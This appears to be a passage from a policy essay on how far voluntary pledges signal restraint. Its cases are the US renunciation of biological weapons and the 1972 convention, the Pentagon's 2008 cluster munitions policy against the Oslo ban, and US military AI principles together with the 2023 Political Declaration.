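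Published doctrine can reveal what a policy leaves out. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) points out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. A rival can see that gap by reading the directive. But Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a requirement for a human "in the loop" that the directive does not contain, and people in Beijing or Moscow may misread it too. Even restraint that requires sacrifice can fail to convince a rival, as it did with Soviet officials who believed that the American renunciation of biological weapons hid a secret programme.

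Indirect evidence of this sort works best on open countries, which have published budgets, a critical press and an inquisitive legislature, so the same pledge may deserve different weight depending on which state makes it. Outside observers can also show that a state is doing something more easily than they can show that it is not.

### Four questions for every pledge

The theory and the difficulties of verification suggest four questions to put to any voluntary pledge, from a state or a company.

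A rival can ask whether the pledge is specific and checkable. A pledge is specific if people who disagree politically would still agree on what would break it. It is checkable if outsiders could detect a breach from evidence they can realistically get. "We will use AI responsibly" is neither. "No AI system will launch a nuclear weapon" is fairly specific but very hard to check. "We will publish test results before each release" is both. A vague pledge can carry some information, as Crawford and Sobel showed, but it cannot constrain its author, because nobody can establish that the author broke it.

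A rival can judge a pledge by what the sender gave up, compared with what it would have done without the pledge. A military that forswears a weapon it could not build, or a company that turns down a customer who was not going to buy, has given up little. An act is stronger evidence of restraint the more an insincere sender would lose by it, so a large budget for an ethics office counts for less than a smaller sacrifice that closes off a valuable option. A pledge that only describes decisions already made is also a weak signal.

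A rival can check whether anyone used the pledge as a reason for or against binding talks, including its author, allies, campaigners, legislators and opponents. This is a question about the pledge's effects, which sincerity does not settle. Voluntary principles can displace a treaty even if the government behind them is honest, and can help prepare one even if it is cynical. Direct evidence would be a speech, vote or negotiating paper that cites the pledge. Without that, the rival has only timing to go on, which is weaker evidence.

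*Did it survive a change of government or of incentives?* For a state, the test might be an election or a war. For a company, it might be a new chief executive, a large contract or a competitor that has pulled ahead. Age alone is poor evidence of restraint, because a pledge can last for years if nobody has a reason to break it. A pledge kept after it has become a disadvantage is much stronger evidence. A rival that has to decide before any such test can at least consider how hard the pledge would be to reverse. A minister can withdraw a policy memo in an afternoon, but rebuilding a destroyed stockpile or repealing a statute takes time, money or votes, and rivals would probably notice.

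## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the 1972 treaty

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, which use disease-causing organisms to kill or disable people, livestock or crops. He asked no other country for anything in return. Within two and a half years, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning these weapons. The episode is probably the best historical support for the view that voluntary restraint can prepare the way for a binding agreement. But during the same years, the Soviet Union began building the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

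### From a British draft to a treaty

Diplomats had long dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of both in war but lets states make and keep them. Britain, which had abandoned its own biological programme, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in a 1968 working paper, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018). It followed with a draft convention in July 1969.

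Nixon made his announcement on 25 November, after a National Security Council review concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. He said the country would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He also endorsed the British initiative. The US State Department's historians write that the announcement was meant to lead to two binding steps, a convention on biological weapons and Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had never joined. The announcement did not mention toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce. After members of Congress pointed this out, Nixon renounced toxin weapons too in February 1970. The military then disposed of its stocks while American and foreign reporters watched.

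For sixteen months after the announcement, the Soviet Union kept insisting on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, which many non-aligned countries also preferred. On 30 March 1971 it suddenly proposed a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. The Press's *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971) noted that this ended two years of Soviet criticism of the British draft. The American and Soviet delegations submitted identical texts on 5 August, and Time reported that both ambassadors left the room visibly delighted. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, retaining or transferring these weapons.

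### What the renunciation added

Britain had already supplied the idea of a separate treaty and much of its content, but the renunciation gave the United States a reason to want such a treaty. In spring 1971, Kissinger told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that a treaty "would bind other countries to the position we have already adopted unilaterally". A government that still had a biological arsenal to protect would have had much less reason to press for a ban.

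American diplomats also used the renunciation as an argument in Geneva. At a meeting recorded in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *CCD/PV.491*, the American delegate James Leonard said he hoped other governments would take the same decision and make it binding through a convention. He was disappointed that other key countries were not yet ready. The United States thus cited its own voluntary pledge in favour of binding talks, whereas American officials would later use their cluster munitions policy to argue against a ban.

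It is much less certain that the renunciation changed minds in Moscow. In *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, written the day the Soviet draft appeared, Guhin said the shift apparently rested partly on an expectation that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. The Soviet ambassador had hinted as much earlier. Nixon himself had linked ratification to the renunciation, so his announcement may also have played a part. But Guhin's explanation suggests that Moscow was responding at least partly to an expected legal commitment, not just to the destruction of American stocks. If so, Moscow had to wait for that commitment, because the Senate approved neither the protocol nor the convention during Nixon's first term.

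Soviet leaders may have accepted the treaty because they did not intend to obey it. A review in The New York Review of Books of a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former manager of the Soviet programme, says that the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to use the convention as cover for it. The Soviet records that might settle the matter remain closed. On the available evidence, the American renunciation still contributed substantially to the treaty, even if the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign. It made the United States a committed sponsor of the British proposal, and without the renunciation a treaty by 1972 seems unlikely.

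### How much the United States gave up

Kissinger's memorandum said that biological weapons had "questionable utility", and the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal. Some of the advice behind the decision was also openly self-interested. In September 1969 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued in a memorandum to Kissinger that an American programme would pioneer methods that would leak out and that other states could then copy. By that reasoning, stopping would make the United States safer even if the Soviet Union continued. A rival could therefore infer little about broader American intentions from the decision, since a hostile government might have done the same.

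Jonathan Tucker, a historian of biological weapons, complicates the view that they were nearly worthless. He wrote in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that secret American field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a massive scale. He considered it plausible that planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile developing countries, and that Nixon was misleading those countries into thinking the weapons were not worth the effort. This would have made the renunciation less useful as reassurance, because a government cannot easily persuade poorer states that a weapon is useless while persuading its main rival that giving it up was a sacrifice.

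The United States was willing to ban weapons it had no plans to use, but it protected the ones it valued. Its forces were using herbicides in Vietnam, despite much criticism at home and abroad. When the Soviet draft arrived in 1971, American officials planned to firmly reject any clause implying that the Geneva Protocol prohibited herbicides or tear gas in war.

Still, the United States carried out its renunciation by destroying usable weapons and converting the plants and laboratories that had developed and produced them, which made the decision hard to reverse. The pledge was also specific. Outsiders could check part of it by watching the disposal, but they had no way to check the promise to confine research to defence, because work on dangerous organisms can help develop either a vaccine or a weapon. Soviet officials had particular reason to doubt such a promise, since their own institutes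 often did both offensive and defensive work.

### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet programme dated from about 1928 and was in poor shape when Nixon acted. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes this partly to the rise of nuclear weapons and partly to the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose political influence had kept modern genetics out of Soviet biology for decades. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the programme, said that the military command had considered ending it. Zilinskas thinks the American decision may have strengthened the officials who saw no need for biological weapons. Soviet restraint was therefore possible in 1969.

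Ovchinnikov helped turn the decision the other way. He knew about Western advances in genetic engineering, feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind and concluded that military money was the quickest remedy. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research and wanted influence and funds. His main ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. The General Staff had its own worries, including American strategic superiority and a border conflict with China in 1969.

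The Soviet leadership made its decision between 1969 and 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the convention. The new programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight reserve plants that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

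The treaty seems mainly to have made this programme more secret. Because the work was about to become illegal, Soviet officials classified it more highly than nuclear weapons, and few people knew of it, even on the General Staff. Alibek later met Foreign Ministry officials who seemed unaware of what the army was doing. A Soviet diplomat could therefore have negotiated the ban in good faith, but his sincerity would not have shown what his government planned.

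### Whether Moscow believed the renunciation

Zilinskas lists distrust of Nixon's decision among the important influences on Soviet policy, but his evidence is mixed. Every former weapons scientist he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude, but others, especially in the military, may have believed them.

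The heads of the Soviet intelligence services probably knew that the American renunciation was real, since they saw the raw reports. Zilinskas writes that Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities to the General Staff, which helped to secure money for new weapons. Alibek later came to think that the most senior officials must have known that the United States had no serious programme after 1969, and that they kept up the claim to give scientists "a sense of urgency". Neither man had access to the leadership's discussions, so this is an inference, though a plausible one.

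American openness did little to help. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former weapons facilities that were becoming cancer research laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. His reaction cannot explain the Soviet expansion, which the leadership had already approved, but it shows how little a tour of a few buildings can prove. Moscow suspected that the work had moved to universities and private companies, and no visit to a former army laboratory could have disproved that.

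Careless publications gave the suspicion some support. In 1970 an American army journal for senior officers carried a lead article on "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only people with certain inherited traits. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet readers probably took it that way.

Soviet doubts persisted until the Soviet Union dissolved. In December 1991 Alibek joined an inspection of four American sites. In *Biohazard*, he recalls a briefing at which an intelligence officer pointed out suspicious buildings on satellite photographs. He also recalls that a superior told him, through a colleague, to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons". The American hosts' friendliness made him wary, but he found no evidence of a weapons programme.

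### The false reports from Washington

American agencies also undermined the renunciation. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, according to Leitenberg, they had a double agent claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

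An intelligence service is likely to give more weight to a stolen secret than to a presidential speech, so the operation could have done real harm, though how much it did is disputed. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff drew attention to the deception and connected the false reports with a Soviet decision to intensify biological work in January 1973. The dates fit poorly if Leitenberg is right that the messages had ended eighteen months earlier, although old reports can stay in circulation. *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), a Bangor Daily News article about the history Leitenberg wrote with Zilinskas, said that the false stories might have fuelled the programme and that a mistaken belief seemed to have increased Soviet production of anthrax weapons.

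Leitenberg, who had interviewed former officials and senior scientists, concluded in 2014 that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He noted that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme. The Central Committee documents he had seen do not mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and would not necessarily reveal what leaders believed in 1971. His conclusion also covers only the decision to cheat. The false reports could still have affected the size of the Soviet programme, and at the least they gave its advocates something to show doubters.

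### A treaty without inspectors

American officials placed little value on biological weapons, which made it easier to renounce them and made a weak treaty seem good enough. Kissinger told Nixon that on-site inspection could work only if it was extraordinarily intrusive, for the United States as well as the Soviet Union. Because the weapons were of doubtful use, all the agencies considered a procedure for complaints to the United Nations adequate. Leitenberg writes that the British draft had provided for on-site verification and that the two superpowers removed it. Kissinger wrote in his memorandum that neither the British nor the Soviet draft included it, and his account is probably more reliable because it was written during the negotiations.

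American officials had judged that biological weapons hardly mattered, but Soviet planners, who saw genetic engineering coming, were reaching the opposite conclusion. The treaty's complaint procedure could do little about the Soviet programme that resulted. In 1979 an anthrax epidemic broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility. The outbreak raised suspicions in the West, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Soviet officials blamed infected animals and contaminated meat, and the programme continued for more than a decade.

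The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet laboratory in the programme, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed their Soviet counterparts as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

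The American renunciation survived several changes of president and proof that the Soviet Union had cheated for years. The United States responded to the cheating with diplomatic pressure and did not rebuild its own arsenal. By then the 1972 convention legally bound it, so its conduct is not evidence of how long the original pledge would have lasted without a treaty. The pledge was also easier to keep because the government had never expected to need the weapons.

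The convention gave Washington and London a legal basis for their demands. Nixon's announcement alone could not have done so because it placed no duty on Moscow. But the convention did not get inspectors into the military laboratories. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed, and Russia agreed that September to allow access to the Defence Ministry's biological facilities. Talks on carrying out the agreement ran from 1993 until they broke down in 1996. Three of the ministry's laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

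## The American cluster munitions policy and the 2008 ban

In the summer of 2008 the Pentagon published a policy on cluster munitions and presented it as an alternative to a treaty that 107 governments had just adopted. Nixon's renunciation, by contrast, had helped states reach a treaty. The Pentagon's policy is probably the closest precedent for a defence ministry offering AI principles where other states want a ban.

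A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill civilians decades later. Manufacturers have put the failure rate at 2% to 5% and mine clearance specialists at 10% to 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024).

### Leaving Geneva

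Governments had raised concerns about cluster munitions since the 1960s without much result. Then, in the summer of 2006, Israel fired so many into southern Lebanon that almost a million submunitions were left unexploded. That November, around 30 countries asked the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to address the problem. Russia, the United States and some others refused to speed up the work, and they could block it because the CCW decides by consensus. The parties agreed only that experts should keep discussing the problem. Norway's foreign minister had already announced that his country would host a separate conference.

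In *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, the disarmament researcher John Borrie (2008) describes the Oslo process, which was led by Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments at the first meeting committed to a treaty by the end of 2008 on cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Attendance grew to 68 states in Lima and 138 in Vienna. Many of the newcomers had unexploded submunitions on their soil, and some did not belong to the CCW. This was forum shopping by the supporters of hard law, and it changed both who took part and who could block a text.

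The Oslo process also changed the CCW. On the day before an expert meeting in June 2007, the American delegation told journalists that it now supported negotiations there, though not a ban. In November the parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal", which did not commit them to a treaty. Borrie doubts that they would have agreed even to this without the competition from Oslo. To some observers the American shift looked like a tactic to prevent mass defections, since governments that had left because the CCW would not negotiate could hardly object once it did. The competition led the holdouts to negotiate but gave them no reason to reach an agreement, and Russia told the same November meeting that it saw no need for new rules.

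American allies such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan took part in the negotiations, but they wanted to keep some of their weapons and worried that a ban would make it illegal to fight alongside American forces. At the final conference in Dublin, the negotiators partly met both concerns. Article 21 of the treaty lets members take part in operations with states that use cluster munitions. The treaty's definition of cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. On 28 May 2008 the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, gave up all the cluster bombs his forces had in service. Two days later the conference adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring the weapons.

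Negotiators finished the text eighteen months after Norway's announcement, and those who want to move talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW can reasonably cite that speed. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed away. A Danish ambassador quoted in the Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty* said that countries with more than 90% of the world's stockpiles took no part and had no intention of joining.

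### The Pentagon's alternative

Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, signed the new policy on 19 June 2008, twenty days after negotiators in Dublin adopted the ban. The policy required American forces to stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded after 2018, with no waivers. Until then, a combatant commander, an officer who runs American operations in a region, had to approve any use of munitions that exceeded that limit.

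Parts of the policy were already in place. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Cluster Use Alleged; U.S. Clarifies Policy* points out that the Pentagon had refused since 2005 to buy new weapons above the 1% rate, and that Congress had barred their transfer for that fiscal year. The policy added a promise about the existing stockpile, which held more than 700 million submunitions. Giving up most of them would have been a serious sacrifice, but the deadline was ten years away, when other people would be running the Pentagon. The US State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), a cable with answers for allied governments, explained that replacements would take years to develop and buy. That was a fair reason for a delay, but it meant a rival would learn little about American sincerity before 2018.

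The pledge set a number and a date, but it was much harder to check than the treaty's design rules, which an inspector can verify by counting and weighing submunitions. According to the cable, each branch of the armed forces would verify its own failure rate. That rate depends on soft ground, trees, temperature and the age of the weapon. At the Vienna meeting, Norwegian and British specialists had presented a study of one submunition, the M85, that combined test data with surveys of southern Lebanon. In Borrie's view, the study showed comprehensively that self-destruct devices did not make such weapons acceptable.

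Even so, the American standard would have helped civilians if the Pentagon had kept to it. American and British forces fired roughly 1.8 to 2 million submunitions in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. A 1% failure rate would leave 18,000 to 20,000 unexploded. At the rates clearance specialists report, the figure would be 180,000 to 600,000.

American officials were open about the policy's purpose. Miles (2008), in *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage*, reported for the armed forces' press service that Pentagon officials saw it as "a viable alternative to a complete ban on cluster bombs". They also planned to use it in the CCW talks, which had resumed that week. An American diplomat in Berlin told the German foreign ministry that the policy was vital to reviving those talks. The German official, Gregor Koebel, replied that "after Dublin, this simply does not go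 far enough", and doubted that his parliament would ratify an agreement that resembled it. The cable that records this exchange, US Embassy Berlin's *Germany "Disappointed" with New U.S. Position on Cluster Munitions* (2008), adds that Koebel had been in the job only a few days and that some of his remarks might need to be treated with caution.

In November, a week before the signing ceremony, the US State Department sent its embassies talking points on why the United States would not sign. *Guidance on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) listed the Gates policy first among American efforts to meet the humanitarian concerns behind the treaty. This is direct evidence that the United States offered the policy as a substitute for the treaty, though it does not show that the offer worked. Ninety-four states, including many American allies, signed in December. Even Afghanistan signed, although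 President Hamid Karzai had assured the American ambassador in February that it would not.

Other governments made voluntary pledges in the same period but tied them to the treaty. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* records that in May 2007 Hungary announced a moratorium on use until states concluded a binding agreement, and that Bosnia and Herzegovina did much the same in February 2008. Austria began with a moratorium and turned it into a national law by the end of 2007. These countries gave up far less firepower than the United States would have. Still, a pledge that expires when a treaty is concluded gives the government that made it no reason to prevent the treaty, and outsiders can see that from the wording.

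### The weaker protocol

The United States wanted a binding but weaker agreement, and it pursued a CCW protocol for three more years. Hard law was now competing with other hard law, much as Shaffer and Pollack's account of antagonists would predict. By November 2011 the draft banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. Spector (2011), who headed the American delegation, used his opening statement, *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol*, to urge the parties to finish it. He called the protocol "the only chance" of bringing the largest users and producers under binding rules, and said the 1980 cut-off alone would cover more than two million weapons in the American stockpile. China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave the draft at least tacit support, according to the Arms Control Association.

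More than 50 states refused the draft protocol on 25 November, and the talks collapsed. Of the CCW's 119 parties at the time, 76 had already joined the 2008 convention, which was stricter. The Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* quotes Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, as saying that the draft was "going back on standards already set". The European Parliament declared that members of the 2008 convention had a legal duty to oppose the protocol.

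Countries that had joined the ban would have stayed bound by it, so the main concern about a weaker protocol was its effect on states that had not joined. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2008), an alliance of campaign groups, had warned three years earlier against "a convenient alternative for states that are wavering". Such a state could join the protocol, keep its newer weapons and say that it too had accepted international rules on cluster munitions. States that used cluster munitions could also cite a later treaty that treated those newer weapons as lawful. Some supporters of the ban were still open to a protocol. According to a record of the Oireachtas (2012), the Irish parliament, Ireland's government saw value in binding the states outside the convention and was ready to negotiate a protocol compatible with it.

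Spector's argument was stronger than many campaigners admitted. On the day the protocol failed, the Obama administration announced that it would keep the Gates policy, so the protocol may have seemed to add little to existing US policy. Six years later the Pentagon dropped that policy. If the United States had ratified the protocol, it would still have been legally barred from using the two million older weapons. But a text that permitted newer cluster munitions would probably have given Russia some legal cover in Ukraine. The 50 states' choice was defensible, but it left the CCW with no agreed further work on the subject and the largest stockpiles under no specific treaty limits.

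### The reversal

Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, replaced the Gates policy on 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the prohibition would have begun. Under the new policy, commanders may use weapons with dud rates above 1% in extreme situations to meet immediate needs. Old munitions stay in service until enough better ones exist to replace them, with no deadline. New purchases must still meet the 1% standard or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds.

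The military case for this was respectable. Cluster munitions work well against massed troops, scattered targets and targets whose exact position is unknown. An American official said in 2008 that they made up as much as half of some units' tactical artillery and rocket fire. Without them, an army would have to fire many more ordinary shells, which also do damage. Shanahan and the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Harry Harris, were thinking about a possible war with North Korea, and Shanahan argued in his memo that rivals had built forces designed to keep the Americans at a distance. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, thought keeping to the deadline would have created a "self-imposed capability gap". He described the new policy as a way to buy time.

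Shanahan also blamed years of budgets that had spent too little on replacements. This is the weakest part of the case, since the Pentagon had set the deadline itself and had almost a decade to prepare for it. The Pentagon had taken some steps to keep the promise, however. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying one rocket warhead because up to 5% of its submunitions failed, and it later bought alternatives. The Pentagon seems to have been sincere enough about the pledge to change what it bought, but not to give up the weapons it already had. The pledge survived the change from Bush to Obama, when keeping it required little, but the Pentagon dropped it as the deadline for giving up those weapons approached.

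In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine artillery shells filled with submunitions. Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells during a counteroffensive, and its allies could not make them fast enough. Longer-range missiles with submunitions followed. Ukraine reportedly used them that October to destroy nine Russian helicopters at two airfields, which supports the Pentagon's claim that the weapons are useful. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports at least seven announced transfers by October 2024.

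American law still barred the transfer of cluster munitions above the 1% rate. The administration relied on a section of the Foreign Assistance Act that lets a president provide aid despite other legal restrictions. The statute therefore didn't prevent the transfer either, but the president had to invoke an exception and justify it to Congress in writing, while Shanahan had needed only a memo to set aside the policy.

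Treaty members can also withdraw. On 6 March 2025 Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, became the first state to leave the convention. Forty-seven countries condemned the decision. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, said in a release by the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) that the withdrawal had already affected the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and warned of a wider domino effect. Lithuania is so far the only state to have left, and Vanuatu's accession in September 2025 brought the membership back to 112.

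### Behaviour outside the treaty

The ban has worked well among its members. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's annual survey, reports no new use by any member since 2008. Forty-two members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, which held 179 million submunitions.

Supporters of the ban in Dublin hoped that stigma would restrain the countries that didn't join. One European diplomat pointed to the 1997 landmine treaty, after which most major producers outside it generally stopped laying new mines. The Danish ambassador called that comparison misleading, because cluster munitions supply a large share of some countries' firepower. He has been mostly right. Eighteen countries have stopped making the weapons, but UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025)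 notes that all of them except Argentina have joined the convention. The ban has therefore ended production mainly by gaining members. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

The United States has used cluster munitions in only one attack since 2003, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. This pause began five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though it may have helped prolong it. There were reports in 2026 that Israel, the United States or both had used cluster munitions in Iran, but the campaign's researchers could not verify them.

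Non-members also came under some pressure from their allies. In June 2008 a British minister said that the United States would have to remove its cluster munitions from British territory within eight years. Two days later a colleague explained that the treaty did not require this, but Britain would discuss the matter with Washington.

The stigma does seem to affect what governments admit. Russia denied dropping cluster bombs on Georgia in August 2008, and has denied using them in Ukraine despite extensive evidence that it has. Such denials suggest that using cluster munitions openly has some disadvantage for a government, but they have done little to protect people within range. The survey recorded 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, where both sides have used the weapons.

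The United States may also be facing less diplomatic pressure over its refusal to join the convention. Every year since 2015 the UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution supporting the convention. In December 2025, 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that had not joined the convention. The United States voted against the resolution for the first time, and Russia was the only other state to do so.

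## American principles on military AI and the 2023 Political Declaration

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the Pentagon's first rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no other country had published such a detailed policy. The Pentagon had announced its cluster munitions policy after negotiators finished a treaty, but it issued this directive a year before diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons opened, so the directive is unlikely to have begun as a way of heading off a treaty. When Washington launched the Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, more than 70 countries already considered a treaty necessary, so the declaration is more open to that suspicion.

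### Directive 3000.09 and its senior review

The central rule of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that weapons must allow the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike, so a commander could presumably comply by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

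A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They verify, for instance, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or wait for an operator's input. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. This second review looks for results, such as realistic tests, a completed legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

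Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from these reviews. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at equipment and not at people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

The 2023 revision widened the exemptions to include weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), thought "defending" could cover a great deal. A supply robot with a cannon could fire on enemy tanks, which usually have people inside, without senior approval. The revision also exempted defences located away from the base they protect. If jamming cut the link to the supervisor, such a weapon could still fire unsupervised.

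Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also does not cover laboratory work and early experiments. Mary Wareham of the campaign against autonomous weapons concluded that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure gave project managers the go-ahead, since they now knew which criteria they had to meet.

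It is unclear whether the senior review has ever restrained anything. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, so either no programme had met the conditions or officials had waived the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. The review may have discouraged reckless proposals before they reached the panel, but a rival cannot know whether it did.

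The revision also removed several references to "control", a word American diplomats had repeatedly resisted in international talks. Many supporters of a treaty want to require "meaningful human control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the deletion was for technical accuracy. The deletion also removed wording that treaty supporters could have cited against the United States, though there is no evidence that this was the reason.

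### The five principles and the Declaration

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for its AI. *Responsible* means that staff exercise appropriate judgement and remain accountable for the AI. *Equitable* means that the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". *Traceable* means that the relevant staff understand how a system works, and *reliable* means that the system has defined uses and is tested throughout its life. *Governable* means that the department can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The 2023 directive reprints all five principles and applies them to AI in weapons.

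The Political Declaration extended many of these American principles to other states. The United States presented a first version on 16 February 2023 at the summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. The final text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, contains ten measures. Endorsing states should, among other things, conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", train the people who use AI, test systems throughout their life cycles and be able to deactivate those that behave in unintended ways. The measures cover payroll and promotion software as well as weapons.

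Steene and Jenks (2023) explained the Declaration measure by measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Both worked for the Pentagon, and Steene had helped to develop the Declaration. They wrote that it adds no obligations under international law. They used Directive 3000.09 as their example of senior oversight and traced the measure on bias to the "equitable" principle of 2020. They added that the measure on auditing applies only to a state's own defence staff and gives outsiders no access.

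A rival could check very little of this, as the main commitments show.

| Commitment | Instrument | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive | Little, since the directive does not define "appropriate" |
| Two senior reviews of new autonomous weapons | Directive | That the rule exists, but not which weapons went through it |
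| Steps to minimise unintended bias | 2020 principles, Declaration | Almost nothing |
| Methods and data that staff can audit | 2020 principles, Declaration | Nothing, because the auditors belong to the same ministry |
| Release of "appropriate information" on implementation | Declaration | Whether a government published anything |
| Continued discussions among endorsing states | Declaration | Whether the meetings took place |

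No other country publicly endorsed the first version. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called this that version's main failing. Endorsements grew quickly once the final text appeared. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined by the middle of the month. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives a total of 54 in March 2024, and the State Department's list had reached 58 by late November of that year. China was "notably absent", in Wang's words, although some accounts wrongly list it as an endorser. The list published by the U.S. State Department (2023) includes close allies such as Britain, Germany and Japan, but also Libya, Malawi and San Marino.

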